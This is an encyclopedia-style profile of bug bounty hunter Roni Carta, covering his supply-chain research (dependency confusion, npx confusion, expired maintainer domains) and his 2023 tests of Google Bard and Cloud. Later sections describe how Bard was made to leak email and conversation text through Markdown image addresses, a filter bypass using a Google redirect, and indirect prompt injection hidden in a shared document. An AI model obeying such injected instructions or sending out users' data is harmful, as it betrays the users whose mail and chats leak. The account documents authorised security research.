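# Roni "Lupin" Carta, Bug Bounty Hunter and Security Company Founder

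## Carta's career and company

Roni Carta, who works under the name Lupin, is a French security researcher. He looks for flaws in companies' systems with their permission and collects rewards for reporting them. He also runs Depi, a security company that started in 2023 as Lupin & Holmes. His best-documented work consists of attacks on the software supply chain and tests of Google's AI products. The supply chain is the outside code, tools, accounts and build systems that a company relies on to make its own software. He tested Google's Bard and its successor, Gemini, at contests Google organised.

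Most of the technical detail about this work comes from Carta, on the company's blog, and the company has had a product to sell since 2025. The accounts may still be accurate, but it matters which parts Google, a software maintainer or another outsider has confirmed.

### Bug bounties and live hacking events

A bug bounty is a reward that a company pays to an outsider who finds and reports a security flaw under its published rules. The rules permit probing that would otherwise be a crime in most countries. They specify which sites, apps and systems researchers may attack and which methods are off limits, such as knocking a service offline or reading real customers' data. Some programmes are open to anybody and others only to invited researchers. One bounty platform offers clients either kind, with more than 45,000 researchers for the public version, according to its trade-fair listing, it-sa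 365's *Bug Bounty*.

A researcher who finds a flaw reports it in enough detail for the company to reproduce it. Staff at the company or the platform then triage the report, checking that the flaw is real, in scope and not already reported, since usually only the first reporter gets paid. They rate its severity, roughly by how much damage an attacker could do and how easily, and the payment depends on that rating. Fortune (2017) described the platform HackerOne as a go-between, for retailers in particular, that helped decide what a report was worth. The average payout was then about $500, and one recent payout had reached $30,000. Those figures are old, but the gap between them matters when interpreting a hunter's total earnings. Once the company has fixed the flaw, the researcher may be allowed to publish the details. Many companies refuse, so the public sees only some of any hunter's work.

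A live hacking event fits this into a few days. A company or platform invites a small group of researchers to test chosen systems, often with its own engineers there to judge reports quickly. Google calls its series bugSWAT. At one edition in New Mexico, 38 bug hunters filed 107 reports in three days, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $458,000 at Live Hacking Event*. Their targets included AI products, Android and Google Cloud. The $458,000 total averages about $4,300 per report, or $12,000 per researcher.

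These events also award titles, the highest of which is Most Valuable Hacker. Miller, in *Roni Carta*, a profile for HackerOne, describes the events as more about shared learning than competition. Miller is a marketing director at HackerOne and has an interest in saying so, but Carta's record fits the description. He worked with two other researchers at Google's 2023 event and with one of them again in 2024.

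### Early career and earnings

Carta began programming at 10 and hacking at 13, starting as a "script kiddie", someone who runs other people's attack tools without understanding them, according to InfoconDB's *Roni Carta (Lupin)*, an undated speaker biography. At 16 he broke into his high school's main servers for a project and gained full administrator control. He later placed second in the European round of the 2019 CSAW Red Team competition, a student security contest. His nickname comes from Arsène Lupin, Maurice Leblanc's fictional gentleman thief, whom he discovered at 13. In French Tech Journal's *From Arsène Lupin To Upstream Security*, he recalls thinking, "I can become that guy, but for computers."

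Polytechnique Insights' *Roni Carta* reports that Carta left school, including its online classes, to hack full-time. Miller describes HackerOne's programmes as his substitute for formal education, since a valid report earned him money and an invalid one got him an explanation of why it had failed. He then joined ManoMano, a French online retailer, as a senior security engineer. Lupin & Holmes' *About* says he worked there on penetration tests (searching a given system for exploitable flaws) and red teaming, in which staff act as real intruders against their own employer. Sources differ slightly on when he started working. O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand, in *French Tech Wire*, put his first full-time job at 18, while Tech.eu's *Young "bug bounty hunter" bags $6M pre-seed round for security startup* seems to date the start of his engineering career to age 17.

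By the age of 23, Carta had earned nearly $800,000 in bounties from companies including Google, Amazon and Netflix, according to Tech.eu and Seedcamp (2026), a venture fund that has invested in Carta's company. The two accounts are worded so similarly that they probably come from one source, most likely the company itself, and so don't confirm the figure independently.

*Depi Launch* (Carta, 2025) lists three supply-chain bounties of $50,500, $17,000 and $10,500, which total $78,000. *We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000* (Carta, 2024) describes work by three people, and the amount in its title brings the sum to $128,000. These four publicly traceable figures cover less than a sixth of the $800,000 total. That total is unaudited, but much bounty work stays confidential, so the gap is no reason to disbelieve it.

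Tech.eu and Seedcamp also credit Carta with two Most Valuable Hacker titles at Google events, but neither names the events. One was the 2024 bugSWAT in Las Vegas, where Carta shared the title with the American researcher Justin Gardner, according to Lupin & Holmes' *We hacked Google’s A.I Gemini and leaked its source code* (2025). The pair had already discussed the win in Critical Thinking - Bug Bounty Podcast's *Episode 84* (2024), released on 15 August. The claim rests on the winners' own word, but they made it publicly soon after the event, and Google could easily have contradicted it.

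### Lupin & Holmes

Carta and his brother, Oren Carta-Lag, announced their company, Lupin & Holmes, on 4 April 2023. Carta-Lag, the "Holmes" of the name, was a software engineer who had led the project to open a Madrid branch of the French programming school 42. The names stood for a division of labour, with Lupin for offensive research and Holmes for development. Lupin & Holmes' *Hello World* (2023) set out three aims: to sell security research as a service, to use bug bounties as a source of research ideas, and to build tools.

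The company ended up focusing on tools, and Carta's own chronology suggests that its product, Depi, was there from the beginning. Carta dates the supply-chain research to 2021, when Alex Birsan published work on dependency confusion, an attack that makes a build tool fetch an attacker's public package in place of a private one with the same name. Development of Depi began in late 2022, some months before the brothers announced the company. Bounties paid for much of the development. Citing the newspaper *Les Echos*, Carta says research raised $500,000, enough to build a first working version.

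Depi went on sale in March 2025. Carta (2025) announced in *Depi is Now Available on AWS Marketplace!* that, from July, customers could also pay for it through their Amazon cloud bill. The listing made Depi easier for companies to buy, but it isn't evidence of the product's quality.

In August 2025 Carta presented "Breaking the Chain: Advanced Offensive Strategies in the Software Supply Chain" at DEF CON 33, the hacker convention. Mondoo, a security company that wrote up the convention, names the speakers as Carta and Adnan Khan, a specialist in attacks on build systems. *DEF CON 33* (2025), an attendee's account, gives the venue as the Las Vegas Convention Center. This is the only conference talk by Carta that outside evidence confirms. InfoconDB, a catalogue of security talks, has his biography but lists no presentations. Carta also featured in an April 2025 article on supply-chain attacks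 in Polytechnique Insights' *Facing cyber threats*, alongside Badis Hammi, an academic at Télécom SudParis.

### What Depi does

Modern software consists largely of other people's packages. A project's manifest file lists the packages it needs, and those packages need others, forming a dependency tree. Many security tools read a lockfile, which records the exact package versions chosen for a project at one moment, and check it for known dangers. Carta objects that a lockfile is a snapshot, and that some package managers, such as Python's pip, don't produce one by default.

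Depi reads the lockfiles and also works out the full dependency tree itself. For each package, it then checks what an attacker might compromise: the registry (the store from which developers' tools download code), the source repository, the automated build system, and the maintainer's accounts. For example, it looks for expired email domains, because whoever buys one can receive the maintainer's mail. Depi doesn't search the packages' source code for bugs, and Carta insists that it is not just another inventory of components.

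Carta also insists that the company is not defensive, but this is mostly branding. Although its research method is offensive, clients buy Depi to learn about vulnerabilities before someone exploits them, which is defence in the ordinary sense.

*Depi, Supply Chain Tool*, Lupin & Holmes' product page, lists support for GitHub and the JavaScript, Python and Ruby registries. The cheapest plan scans up to 100 repositories once a week, and the middle plan scans up to 500 every 72 hours. The page also has four endorsements, at least three of them from people with a connection to Carta. Gardner shared the 2024 Google title, Khan co-presented at DEF CON, and Marten Mickos used to run HackerOne. They know the field well, and their opinion of Carta's skill deserves some weight. None of the four endorsements includes figures, such as how many real flaws Depi finds or how many false alarms it raises.

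### The 2026 funding round and the Rollup flaw

On 17 March 2026, Seedcamp announced that Lupin & Holmes had raised $5.9 million in a pre-seed round, the earliest stage of venture funding. Seedcamp and 20VC, investor Harry Stebbings's fund, led the round. Kima Ventures, Purple and the founders of Wiz, Hugging Face and GitGuardian also invested. Carta told Tech.eu that the sum was high for a pre-seed round because the company already had clients, most of them in the Fortune 500. He named only Ledger, the French maker of cryptocurrency hardware wallets. Tech.eu also reports that the company had two co-founders and that Carta now runs it alone, but doesn't give a reason.

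On the same day, the company published two blog posts about a flaw in Rollup, and Seedcamp used the episode as its main evidence that Depi works. Rollup is a free tool that combines many small pieces of JavaScript into one, and other widely used tools depend on it. *One Label Away from Backdooring 80 million installations per week* (Carta, 2026) reports that Rollup is downloaded 78 million times a week.

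The flaw was in the automation around Rollup's code on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. When an outsider proposed a change, a maintainer would read it and apply a label, which started an automatic build. But the build fetched the latest version of the proposal, so someone who changed the code between the review and the fetch could run their own program on the project's build machine. Carta and Khan worked out that this could lead to a backdoored Rollup released under the project's real name. Build jobs on GitHub can share a cache, a store of reusable files, so tampered files from a minor job could end up in the job that prepares a release.

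Rollup's maintainers fixed the problem within days by changing one line in each of two files, which tied the build to one exact version of the proposal. In their note on the fix, as Carta quotes it, they acknowledged "a short time window" in which an outsider could insert code and steal credentials. That confirms the main part of the finding. The evidence for the further route, through the cache to a poisoned release, is the proof of concept that Khan helped Carta build.

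There is some independent support as well. The Linux distribution Debian keeps copies of the source code it ships, and Debian's *repl-artefacts.yml* shows the setting just as Carta describes it. That copy relies on an older version of GitHub's fetching tool than the one in Carta's post, so the weakness had apparently sat in plain view through at least one upgrade. It has no bearing on who noticed first. GitHub has since treated the cache route as a real danger in general. With GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), a change from June, jobs that outsiders can set off may no longer write to a project's main cache. (A separate Rollup flaw, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-27606* (2026) dates to February, concerned the program itself and has nothing to do with this one.)

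So the flaw was real and serious, but the claims for Depi are less well supported. Seedcamp writes that Ledger contained the risk "before a single compromised version reached production", which suggests that compromised versions were on their way. Carta reports no such version and no attack in his post.

Carta (2026) says in *How Ledger Donjon Used Depi to Neutralize a Stealth Supply Chain Threat* that Depi flagged the problem seven days before the patch. But Carta's company reported the flaw to the maintainers, and whoever finds a flaw knows about it before the fix, so the seven days are just the time that finding and fixing it took. A paying client could prepare during that time while other users of Rollup knew nothing. That is a good reason to become a client, but it is a slightly uncomfortable way to run a disclosure. The case study quotes two Ledger employees who praise Depi, but neither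 mentions Rollup or the seven days in the quotations.

The more impressive claim is that Depi found the whole chain with no human involved. Only the company can know whether that's true. If it is, it matters a great deal, because thousands of projects use similar automation and nobody can read it all by hand.

Carta also somewhat overstates the damage a poisoned Rollup could have done, though it would still have been very bad. He finds that Rollup has 82 times as many weekly downloads as the package that did most to spread Shai-Hulud 2.0, a self-copying worm that hit JavaScript packages in November 2025. But downloads are a rough measure of victims, because build servers fetch the same package repeatedly and a project with a lockfile stays on its old version until somebody updates it.

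### The TanStack attack and the change of name

A similar claim followed two months later, about an attack that did happen. On 11 May 2026 a worm spread through packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and several other organisations. Carta (2026) wrote that day in *TanStack Compromised* that Depi had mapped the full attack weeks earlier and alerted every client. Based on this, O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand wrote that Depi "spotted the worm that hit Mistral AI 25 days early".

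Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) confirms that the French AI company was a victim. The worm led to tampered versions of its developer kits, which stayed online for a few hours, and the company found no effect on its wider infrastructure. The 25 days are harder to verify, and the newsletter overstates even what Carta wrote. Carta describes detecting a weakness that the worm later used, not the attack itself. A client could settle the matter by publishing the dated alert.

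The same newsletter reported that Lupin & Holmes had become Depi. French Tech Journal explains that Lupin & Holmes had been the research lab and Depi was the product. Carta also disliked hearing people use "Lupin" as the company's name: "That's my nickname. Stop saying it's the company." Carta, then 24, was about to move from Grenoble to San Francisco.

*Depi*, a comparison page by the competitor Fluid Attacks, updated on 26 November 2026, still lists the parent company under its old name, Lupin & Holmes. Either Depi is a trading name and the legal entity has kept the old name, or the page is out of date. Fluid Attacks puts the company's headcount at ten and its own at 186.

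## Attacks on software supply chains

### Packages, registries and dependency confusion

A package is a bundle of code with a name and a version number. A program called a package manager uses these to fetch the package from a registry. Anyone can publish on the big public registries, which include npm for JavaScript (owned by GitHub), PyPI for Python and RubyGems for Ruby. A name usually goes to whoever registers it first. Many companies also run a private registry for code they don't want to share.

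Suppose a company has an internal package called "acme-billing" and nobody has registered that name in the public registry. An attacker can publish a different "acme-billing" there with a very high version number. A badly configured package manager will check both the company's registry and the public one, and take the higher version. npm packages have long been able to run a script during installation, so the attacker's code may start before anybody has looked at it. The attacker doesn't have to break into the company's network, because the company's own tools fetch the package.

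Alex Birsan publicly disclosed this attack, known as dependency confusion, in February 2021. It worked against 35 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Netflix, according to Malwarebytes' *Researcher’s audacious hack demonstrates new type of supply-chain attack* (2021), and earned Birsan about $130,000 in bounties. In some cases the dangerous behaviour was a documented feature. Willison's *Dependency Confusion* (2021) describes a setting that makes Python's pip check both registries and install whichever version is highest.

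The standard defence against dependency confusion on npm is a scope, a prefix such as "@acme/" that only its owner can publish under. npm's *Threats and Mitigations* recommends scopes and says npm can't detect these attacks itself. Companies therefore have to look for their own exposed package names, which bug bounty hunters or criminals may find first.

### Netflix

To use dependency confusion, an attacker has to learn a company's internal package names. In September 2023 Carta discussed this in a Tokyo hotel with Shubs, co-founder of the security company Assetnote, after a HackerOne event for PayPal. Websites often leak the names because the JavaScript they send to visitors can still list the packages that went into it. Assetnote already had a large collection of such code.

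*Netflix Vulnerability* (Carta, 2025) describes a search for unclaimed npm package names in the JavaScript of web pages. An automated browser opened each page and recorded every file that loaded, because many modern pages load further scripts only once they are running, and a simple scraper would miss those. A parser then analyzed the grammatical structure of the JavaScript and extracted package names, including some that a plain text search would miss. Depi checked which of those names nobody had claimed on npm.

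After searching about a terabyte of JavaScript, Carta's team noticed nf-cl-logger, a logging helper in a script on a Netflix domain. Carta doubted that any Netflix machine would request it from the public registry, and the team initially shelved the idea of publishing a package under that name. They published one on 1 October 2024 at 10:57 UTC. At 17:48 UTC the next day, their server received ten requests in quick succession from a Netflix address. They disabled the package and reported the flaw.

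That makes the wait about 31 hours, although the post also refers to "four days of suspense". The shorter figure is probably right, because the log entry's machine timestamp converts to 17:48 on 2 October.

The log is good evidence that a Netflix machine contacted the server. The address belongs to a network registered to Netflix, and the request came from a Mac, which suggests a developer's laptop or a temporary build machine. Carta calls the result remote code execution, but the published entry has no username or machine name that would show code running there, so that claim rests on his description of the package. He thanks Netflix for fixing the problem, but gives no bounty amount and quotes no statement from the company. His account is still plausible, because Netflix was on Birsan's list in 2021 and one forgotten package name is enough to repeat the mistake.

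### The acquired company

The largest bounty in this group came from a company Carta doesn't name. He and another hunter, Snorlhax, had worked on its programme for years. In *How We Hacked a Software Supply Chain for $50K* (Carta, 2025), he says they decided to look at a business the company had recently bought. Newly acquired firms often have weaker security than the parent, and few hunters check them. The programme's rules covered anything the company owned.

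They searched the subsidiary's website code for package names and found an npm scope, but the subsidiary had already registered it, so they couldn't take it over. They also searched GitHub for leaked code and found none. Then they searched Google for the scope's name and found the subsidiary's account on Docker Hub, a registry for Docker images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. One of the subsidiary's images contained the complete server-side source code of a main product.

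It also contained two credentials, one of which was a temporary token that the automated build had used to log in to GitHub. Such tokens expire when the build job ends, but this job ran two more steps after publishing the image. Somebody watching Docker Hub could have downloaded the token while it still worked.

The other credential was an npm token in a file that the build had copied into the image and later deleted. Docker stores an image as a stack of read-only layers, roughly one for each build instruction. Deleting a file adds a layer that hides it but leaves it in the layer underneath. Carta and Snorlhax unpacked the layers and recovered the token, which let them read and change the subsidiary's private packages.

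An attacker could have used the token to publish a poisoned update to an internal package. The product accepted minor updates automatically, so developers' laptops and build servers would have installed the update, and production servers might have too. Carta's introduction describes this as an attack "allowing for" remote code execution on all of them, but the post doesn't report that he and Snorlhax published anything. They showed the company a working token and explained what it made possible. The company paid them $50,500, far above its normal scale.

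The finding dates from around July 2024, although the post opens in 2021, when the two hunters met. Carta writes that they finished about a month before Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, published its August 2024 ArtiPACKED article on the same weakness in temporary GitHub tokens. SC Media's *Severe supply chain flaw impacting newly acquired firm nets over $50K reward* also covered the case, but its details come from Carta's post, so it isn't independent confirmation.

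### Expired email domains

An attacker with access to a maintainer's account can publish packages under it without relying on confusion over package names. If the domain of the maintainer's email address has expired, an attacker may be able to get into the account by registering the domain and receiving the password-reset emails.

Matthew Bryant tried this on npm in January 2022 and described it in The Hacker Blog's *"Zero-Days" Without Incident*. Bryant checked the email addresses that npm published for maintainers of its 1,000 most popular packages and their dependencies. One address, belonging to a maintainer of ajv-formats, used an expired domain. The package had about five million installs a week. Bryant bought the domain and requested a password reset. npm had blocked resets for that account, but lifted the block after Bryant sent its support staff a deliberately basic request. Bryant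 logged in, published nothing and handed everything back to the owner. GitHub refused to pay a bounty because it counted contacting support as social engineering, and said it already had protections in place.

Researchers from Microsoft and North Carolina State University had found 2,818 npm maintainers with expired email domains, according to The Record's *Thousands of npm accounts use email addresses with expired domains*.

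Carta's team read Bryant's work in 2022 and wrote a program to look for such domains, which later became one of Depi's first checks. *Hacking Millions of companies around the world with 10$* (Carta, 2024) describes two results. In one, from September 2023, Carta and Snorlhax scanned the email addresses of people who contributed code on GitHub for a company with more than $25 billion in revenue. One contributor's account still had a secondary address on an expired domain, and GitHub would send a reset link there. With the company's explicit permission, they bought the domain for a couple of dollars and took over the account. This gave them access to internal source code, and they earned a $12,600 bounty. Carta doesn't name the company, so outsiders can't check the story.

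In the second case, Depi flagged Steve Mao, a maintainer whose packages had 54.8 million downloads in one month, because a former employer had let its domain lapse. Mao confirmed that his old work email address was still attached to his GitHub account and removed it. "I hadn't encountered attacks using expired email domains before," he says in the post.

But Mao also said that his main npm address no longer used that domain. npm warns that a package's public record keeps the address its publisher had at the time, so scans produce false alarms. The danger to Mao's GitHub account was real, but controlling it wouldn't automatically have given an attacker the right to publish on npm. The download figure therefore measures how much harm a successful attack could have done, and the post doesn't show that an attack would have succeeded. The post's title is misleading, since nobody hacked millions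 of companies.

### The node-ipc compromise

On 14 May 2026, somebody published three malicious versions of node-ipc, a JavaScript package that lets programs on the same computer exchange messages. Upwind, a security company, says the package is downloaded about 3.35 million times a month. The added code stole passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets from machines that loaded the package.

Carta (2026), in *node-ipc Compromised*, argued the same day that the attacker had probably taken over a maintainer's account through an expired domain. The registry shows that an account called atiertant published all three versions within 55 seconds. The account had published nothing for four years and had never released a version of node-ipc before. Its contact address was on the domain of a software company that seems to have closed, and someone had since re-registered the domain and set it up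 to receive mail. Carta infers that the attacker reset the account's password, but says he didn't observe a reset. He separates what he knows from what he infers more carefully here than in some of the company's other posts.

Others reached the same explanation. Socket's *Popular node-ipc npm Package Infected with Credential Stealer* (2026) credits Ian Ahl, the technology chief of the security company Permiso, with first identifying the route publicly. Socket notes that this explanation assumes the account's recovery address was on the lapsed domain. The next day, Snyk's *Malicious node-ipc versions published to npm in suspected maintainer account compromise* (2026) called it the strongest hypothesis, but not fully proven. StepSecurity initially left open the possibility that somebody had added the account as a maintainer just for the attack.

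OSV's *MAL-2026-3744* (2026), the public malware record, last changed on 29 May, attributes the malicious versions to a "compromised maintainer account" but does not establish how the attacker got in. None of these reports cites a password reset log from npm, which would settle the question. npm says it checks for expired domains and disables password resets for the affected accounts, but this domain had been expired for about 16 months, going by the dates in Ahl's post, which HEAL Security's *node-ipc npm Package with 822K Weekly Downloads Compromised in Supply Chain Attack* reproduces. Either npm missed it or something removed the block, as happened to Bryant. The expired domain is still the most likely explanation.

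The sources also disagree about when the domain changed hands. Carta says 10 March 2026, while Ahl and Upwind say 7 May. The date matters because Carta says Depi flagged the account for its lapsed domain on 29 April, 15 days before the attack. If someone had bought the domain in March, it would no longer have been lapsed in April, so the May date fits his claim better.

Carta says that Depi flagged a weak account but did not detect the malicious code, which he credits to independent researchers. The warning was useful if clients acted on it, but it was not much of a prediction, given how many maintainers have had expired domains. The post doesn't give the number of similar alerts clients received. It also doesn't mention any warning to npm or to node-ipc's lead developer, although the company had written to Mao directly in 2024 and may have warned them as well. If the domain was still for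 sale until 7 May, anyone who knew could have removed the weakness by buying it.

### npx confusion

npx is a tool that comes with npm and runs a command from a package, downloading the package first if necessary. The command doesn't have to share the package's name. A package called "@acme/build-tools" might provide a command called "acme-build", and in scoped packages the two can't match exactly, because a command name can't contain the slash.

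When a developer runs "npx acme-build", npx first looks for that command on the developer's machine. If it finds nothing, it treats "acme-build" as a package name and requests that package from the registry. If nobody has registered the name, an attacker can. A developer may never notice the problem while working in the right project folder, then run the same command from another folder and get the attacker's package. Scopes, the usual defence against dependency confusion, make this version of it more likely.

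In *npx Used Confusion and It's Super Effective*, on the company's blog, V.M. (2026) describes a discovery and credits it to the team. At a HackerOne event in January 2024, the team found a project file in the target company's website code that used npx to run a command with no package of the same name. They registered the name and showed that their code could run. The target closed the report as "informative", a label for findings that need no action, because it didn't believe anyone would install such a package. The team kept going until signals came back from their test packages, and the target then paid $30,000. V.M. says later findings mostly affected Fortune 500 companies, but doesn't name any.

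The name "npx confusion" was in use by 2024, before the 2025 DEF CON talk in which V.M. says the team introduced it. The show notes for *Episode 74* of Critical Thinking - Bug Bounty Podcast, a 2024 interview with Carta, list a segment called "Grafana NPX Confusion".

V.M. cites some outside evidence of the scale. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido counted 121,539 downloads of 128 previously unclaimed package names over seven months. V.M. later calls these "executions", which is an overstatement because registry mirrors and security scanners also download packages without running them. Three names made up 79% of the total. The other 125 averaged about 200 downloads each, or roughly one a day. Automated traffic could account for much of that, but the downloads of the top three are harder to explain that way.

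V.M. also argues that AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by running commands, make the problem worse. Agents often use npx to fetch tools. If an agent requests a command whose name was unclaimed until an attacker registered it, the agent may run the attacker's code, possibly many times on many machines.

Part of this follows from how npx works. According to V.M.'s reading of its code, npx asks a person at a keyboard to confirm before it installs a missing package, but in an automated session it only logs a warning and installs the package. An agent in such a session would therefore skip the one point where a human might have become suspicious.

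The rest of the argument is untested. V.M. writes in the post that an agent "will not question whether that package should exist", but reports no experiment with one, and the download figures don't distinguish agents from people or build servers. Some agents ask the user before running a command, and some run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that would limit the damage. The argument is plausible, and a researcher could easily test it by giving several agents a project with an unclaimed command name and counting how many run it.

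### The ethics of planting test packages

Much of this work involves putting a package on a public registry and waiting for someone else's computer to run it. A bounty programme can give permission for the company's own machines, but not for those of a contractor, a customer or a stranger who happens to install a package with the same name. The registry hasn't agreed either. npm has a "zero tolerance" policy for malicious packages and asks users to report suspected dependency confusion. Even a package with no malicious code can do harm by replacing the one a build needed, which Carta concedes could crash some automated jobs.

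He replies that an ethical test should send only a minimal signal that the code ran, carry no heavy payload and have an off-switch. At Netflix, the team used the off-switch as soon as the first signals arrived. He adds that researchers must always get explicit permission before an account takeover.

These rules reduce the damage, but they don't solve the problem of consent, since nobody knows in advance whose machine will respond. The company's own wording sometimes adds to the concern. V.M. describes uploading "a malicious payload that appears legitimate" and mentions "successful data exfil (albeit harmless)", meaning that the packages sent out some data, which could be as little as a machine's name but sounds like more than a bare signal.

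Bryant stopped earlier, deciding after taking over the ajv-formats account that a test update would be unnecessary and "potentially reckless". The cases differ because millions of people had already installed ajv-formats, while an unclaimed name has no legitimate users on the public registry. A researcher who registers such a name also keeps it away from criminals, and companies sometimes ignore a warning until they see proof, as the first npx report shows. On balance, a small test under an unclaimed name seems defensible when the programme's rules allow it, but a test update to a package that strangers already use does not.

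npm is now making some of these tests harder. Since July 2026 it has scanned new packages before anyone can install them, and it may hold or block them, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026). Packages with "dual-use" content, which has both legitimate and harmful uses, must declare it. OpenSourceMalware adds that they need a file explaining their purpose, and that npm may act against the accounts of publishers it blocks. A researcher could be open about a test in that file, although a company that read it would know the test was coming.

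Version 12 of npm also turns off installation scripts by default, as GitHub announced in June. That removes the easiest way for a package installed by mistake to run code, whether a researcher or a criminal planted it. The change does much less against npx confusion, because npx is meant to run the command it downloads. It also wouldn't have stopped the node-ipc attack, whose code ran when a program loaded the package.

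## The 2023 tests of Google Bard and Google Cloud

### The invitation

Carta began testing AI products as another hacker's guest. In June 2023, Joseph Thacker, a security researcher known as rez0, and Justin Gardner applied to a Google bugSWAT event on products built on language models, the programs behind chatbots. Both were accepted, for an event with fewer than 20 places. Carta hadn't applied, but Google let participants bring one or two top hackers who would be in Las Vegas for DEF CON in August. Carta was already there for a HackerOne event, so Thacker asked Google whether Carta could come, and Google agreed.

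Carta writes that Google booked a hotel suite for one day, where four hunters worked alongside its bounty team. Bug hunters normally have to work out how a company's servers behave from the outside, but here they could ask the engineers, who checked the source code and told them which ideas would not work.

In a review of its 2023 bounty programmes, Google (2024) confirms the event and says it led to 35 reports and more than $87,000 in rewards. The review lists Carta's post among the results but doesn't describe the individual flaws.

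### Another user's image

Thacker had found a flaw in Bard's new picture-description feature before Carta arrived. When a user uploaded a picture, Google stored it under a path, a kind of internal address, and the user's browser sent that path with the request for a description. Thacker uploaded a picture from one account, copied its path and put it into a request from a second account. Bard described the first account's picture because the server never checked who owned it. Bard could also read text in images, so the flaw would have exposed the figures in a photographed bank statement.

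Carta writes that this opened up "any picture uploaded by the victim", which is a slight overstatement because an attacker would first have needed the picture's path. The example path in the post contains what looks like a timestamp followed by 20 random-looking characters, and a label suggesting that the file expired after a day. Thacker knew the path because he controlled both accounts, and Carta doesn't explain how an attacker would learn the path to a stranger's picture. Exploiting the missing check would have been difficult without a second flaw that leaked the paths.

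### Two flaws in Google Cloud

Thacker's discovery spurred Carta to look for a bug himself. He chose the Google Cloud Console, the website where customers manage the computing they rent from Google. The contest included the site because it had new AI features. The site requested data from its server in a query language called GraphQL. Each query carried a signature, a code that no longer matches if anyone changes the query. Google had calculated the signatures in advance and written them into the site's code, so a visitor could reuse a signed query but not sign a new one.

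A signature can't cover itself, so the server left signatures out when it checked whether a query had changed. Carta and Thacker could therefore attach many copies of the same valid signature to a query. They guessed that the server would check every copy, so they timed its replies. A reply took 0.9 seconds with 10 copies and 11.7 seconds with 100,000. After Google permitted further testing, they sent a million copies and waited 109 seconds.

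Those times fit their guess but probably overstate the server's work, because Carta's script timed the whole exchange, including the upload. A million copies of the signature in the published script come to about 33 megabytes, so a slow connection could account for a good part of the 109 seconds. Carta thought the flaw was unlikely to take Google's service down, since Google would add capacity while it dealt with an attack. Google paid $1,000 for the flaw and another $5,000 for the "Coolest Bug of the Event".

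Next, the pair wanted to forge a signature so they could send their own queries. Thacker asked the engineers how the signing worked. One of them looked through the code, said "Oh", and began discussing a possible security incident with colleagues. Somebody had written the secret signing key directly into the source code, and the key was a sentence rather than random characters.

The engineers thought no outsider could have guessed it. They debated in front of the hunters whether a question deserved a bounty, and settled on $1,000. They also spent a few hours dropping the sentence into their conversation as a joke, which Carta learned only later. The payment seems fair, because Google might not have noticed the problem otherwise, but a hunter working alone from home could hardly have found it.

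### Email theft through an image

Google extended the contest to the end of September. By then Carta was in Japan, on the same trip where he talked with Shubs about package names. Gardner was there too, and Carta learned that Gardner also had a place in the contest. They began taking Bard's code apart together but made no progress.

Then Google launched Bard Extensions, which let the chatbot read a user's Gmail, Drive and documents. Thacker messaged them 20 minutes after the announcement. Carta, who was working in the hotel lobby, noticed that Bard's answers could contain Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. Markdown can also place an image on a page by giving the image's web address, and a browser contacts that address automatically to fetch the picture. Since an address can have extra text at the end, Carta saw a way to get email out of Google:

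1. An instruction tells Bard to find the latest email and copy its text.
2. Bard writes an image address that points to the attacker's server and has the email text at the end.
3. The user's browser tries to load the image, and in doing so sends the text to the attacker.

The user doesn't have to click on anything in Bard's answer.

The first attempt failed because of Bard's content security policy. This is a list, sent by a website, of the domains from which the browser may load images, scripts and other material. Carta's test server wasn't on the list, so the browser blocked the request.

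Gardner then read the list more closely. It allowed images from any address ending in googleusercontent.com. Google owns that domain but also assigns addresses on it to servers it rents out. Bard could check only an image's domain, not who controlled the server, so any Google Cloud customer could run a server whose images the rule allowed.

Gardner rented one, and Carta wrote the instruction to Bard, but Bard itself refused to answer, apparently because a filter checked the request for that domain. Gardner knew of a google.com address that forwards browsers to other sites, and google.com was also on the list. The pair routed the request through that address and disguised the spelling of the final destination so that the filter wouldn't detect it. This time the text of an email reached Gardner's server, which turned it into an image and sent it back to the chat as proof.

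### Reaching a victim

Carta describes the result as stealing "our victim's emails", but the prompt in his post fetches the email of whoever types it into their own chat. An attacker can't type into a stranger's chat, so they would have to persuade the victim to paste in the prompt or get Bard to read it somewhere else.

The second approach is a form of prompt injection, in which text makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. In the indirect form, the attacker hides the text in material the model will read, such as a web page or a document. This works because the model receives the user's request and the material as one stream of text and can't reliably tell which parts to obey.

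Security researcher Johann Rehberger, working with Thacker and Kai Greshake, demonstrated this against Bard at about the same time. *Hacking Google Bard*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes a Google document with instructions disguised as a notice from a legal department. Anyone can share such a document with a stranger without the stranger accepting it. When the victim used Bard on the document, Bard followed the instructions, put the first 20 words of the conversation into an image address and displayed the image. Rehberger needed ten tries to find wording that worked.

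This group also got past the browser rule through Google's own domains. They used Apps Script, a Google service that runs users' small programs at a google.com address. Their program wrote whatever it received into another Google document. In *How a Prompt Injection Vulnerability Led to Data Exfiltration*, written for HackerOne, Singh says the group had all of this working within 24 hours of the launch of Bard Extensions.

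Carta and Gardner showed that Bard could leak email, and Rehberger's group showed that a stranger's document could make Bard leak the user's conversation. Neither account shows the full attack, in which a document sent by a stranger makes Bard open the victim's Gmail and send out what it finds. The full attack would probably have worked, but Bard might have handled a request to search Gmail differently when it came from a document. Testing this would have made the $20,000 finding more convincing.

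Carta writes that the two groups had the same idea without communicating, although Thacker belonged to both teams. That is easy to believe, because the image trick was already known and was an obvious thing to try once Bard could read private documents. Rehberger had reported it to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, and Microsoft had tightened the browser rule for its Bing chatbot that May.

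### Payments and types of flaw

Google paid Carta and Gardner $20,000 for the Gmail finding, and $1,337 more for the third-coolest bug of the event. With the $6,000 for the repeated signatures and the $1,000 for the signing key, these payments total $28,337. Carta puts the team's total at $50,000 but doesn't itemise the remaining $21,700 or so. Some of it may be for Thacker's image flaw, for which Carta gives no amount. He also mentions three "coolest bug" bonuses but lists only two.

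If both totals are right, the team won well over half of the money Google paid out. Thacker came first in the contest, Carta second and Gardner third. Carta's placing is a strong result for somebody who joined two months late, though much of the work was joint and he doesn't give his own share.

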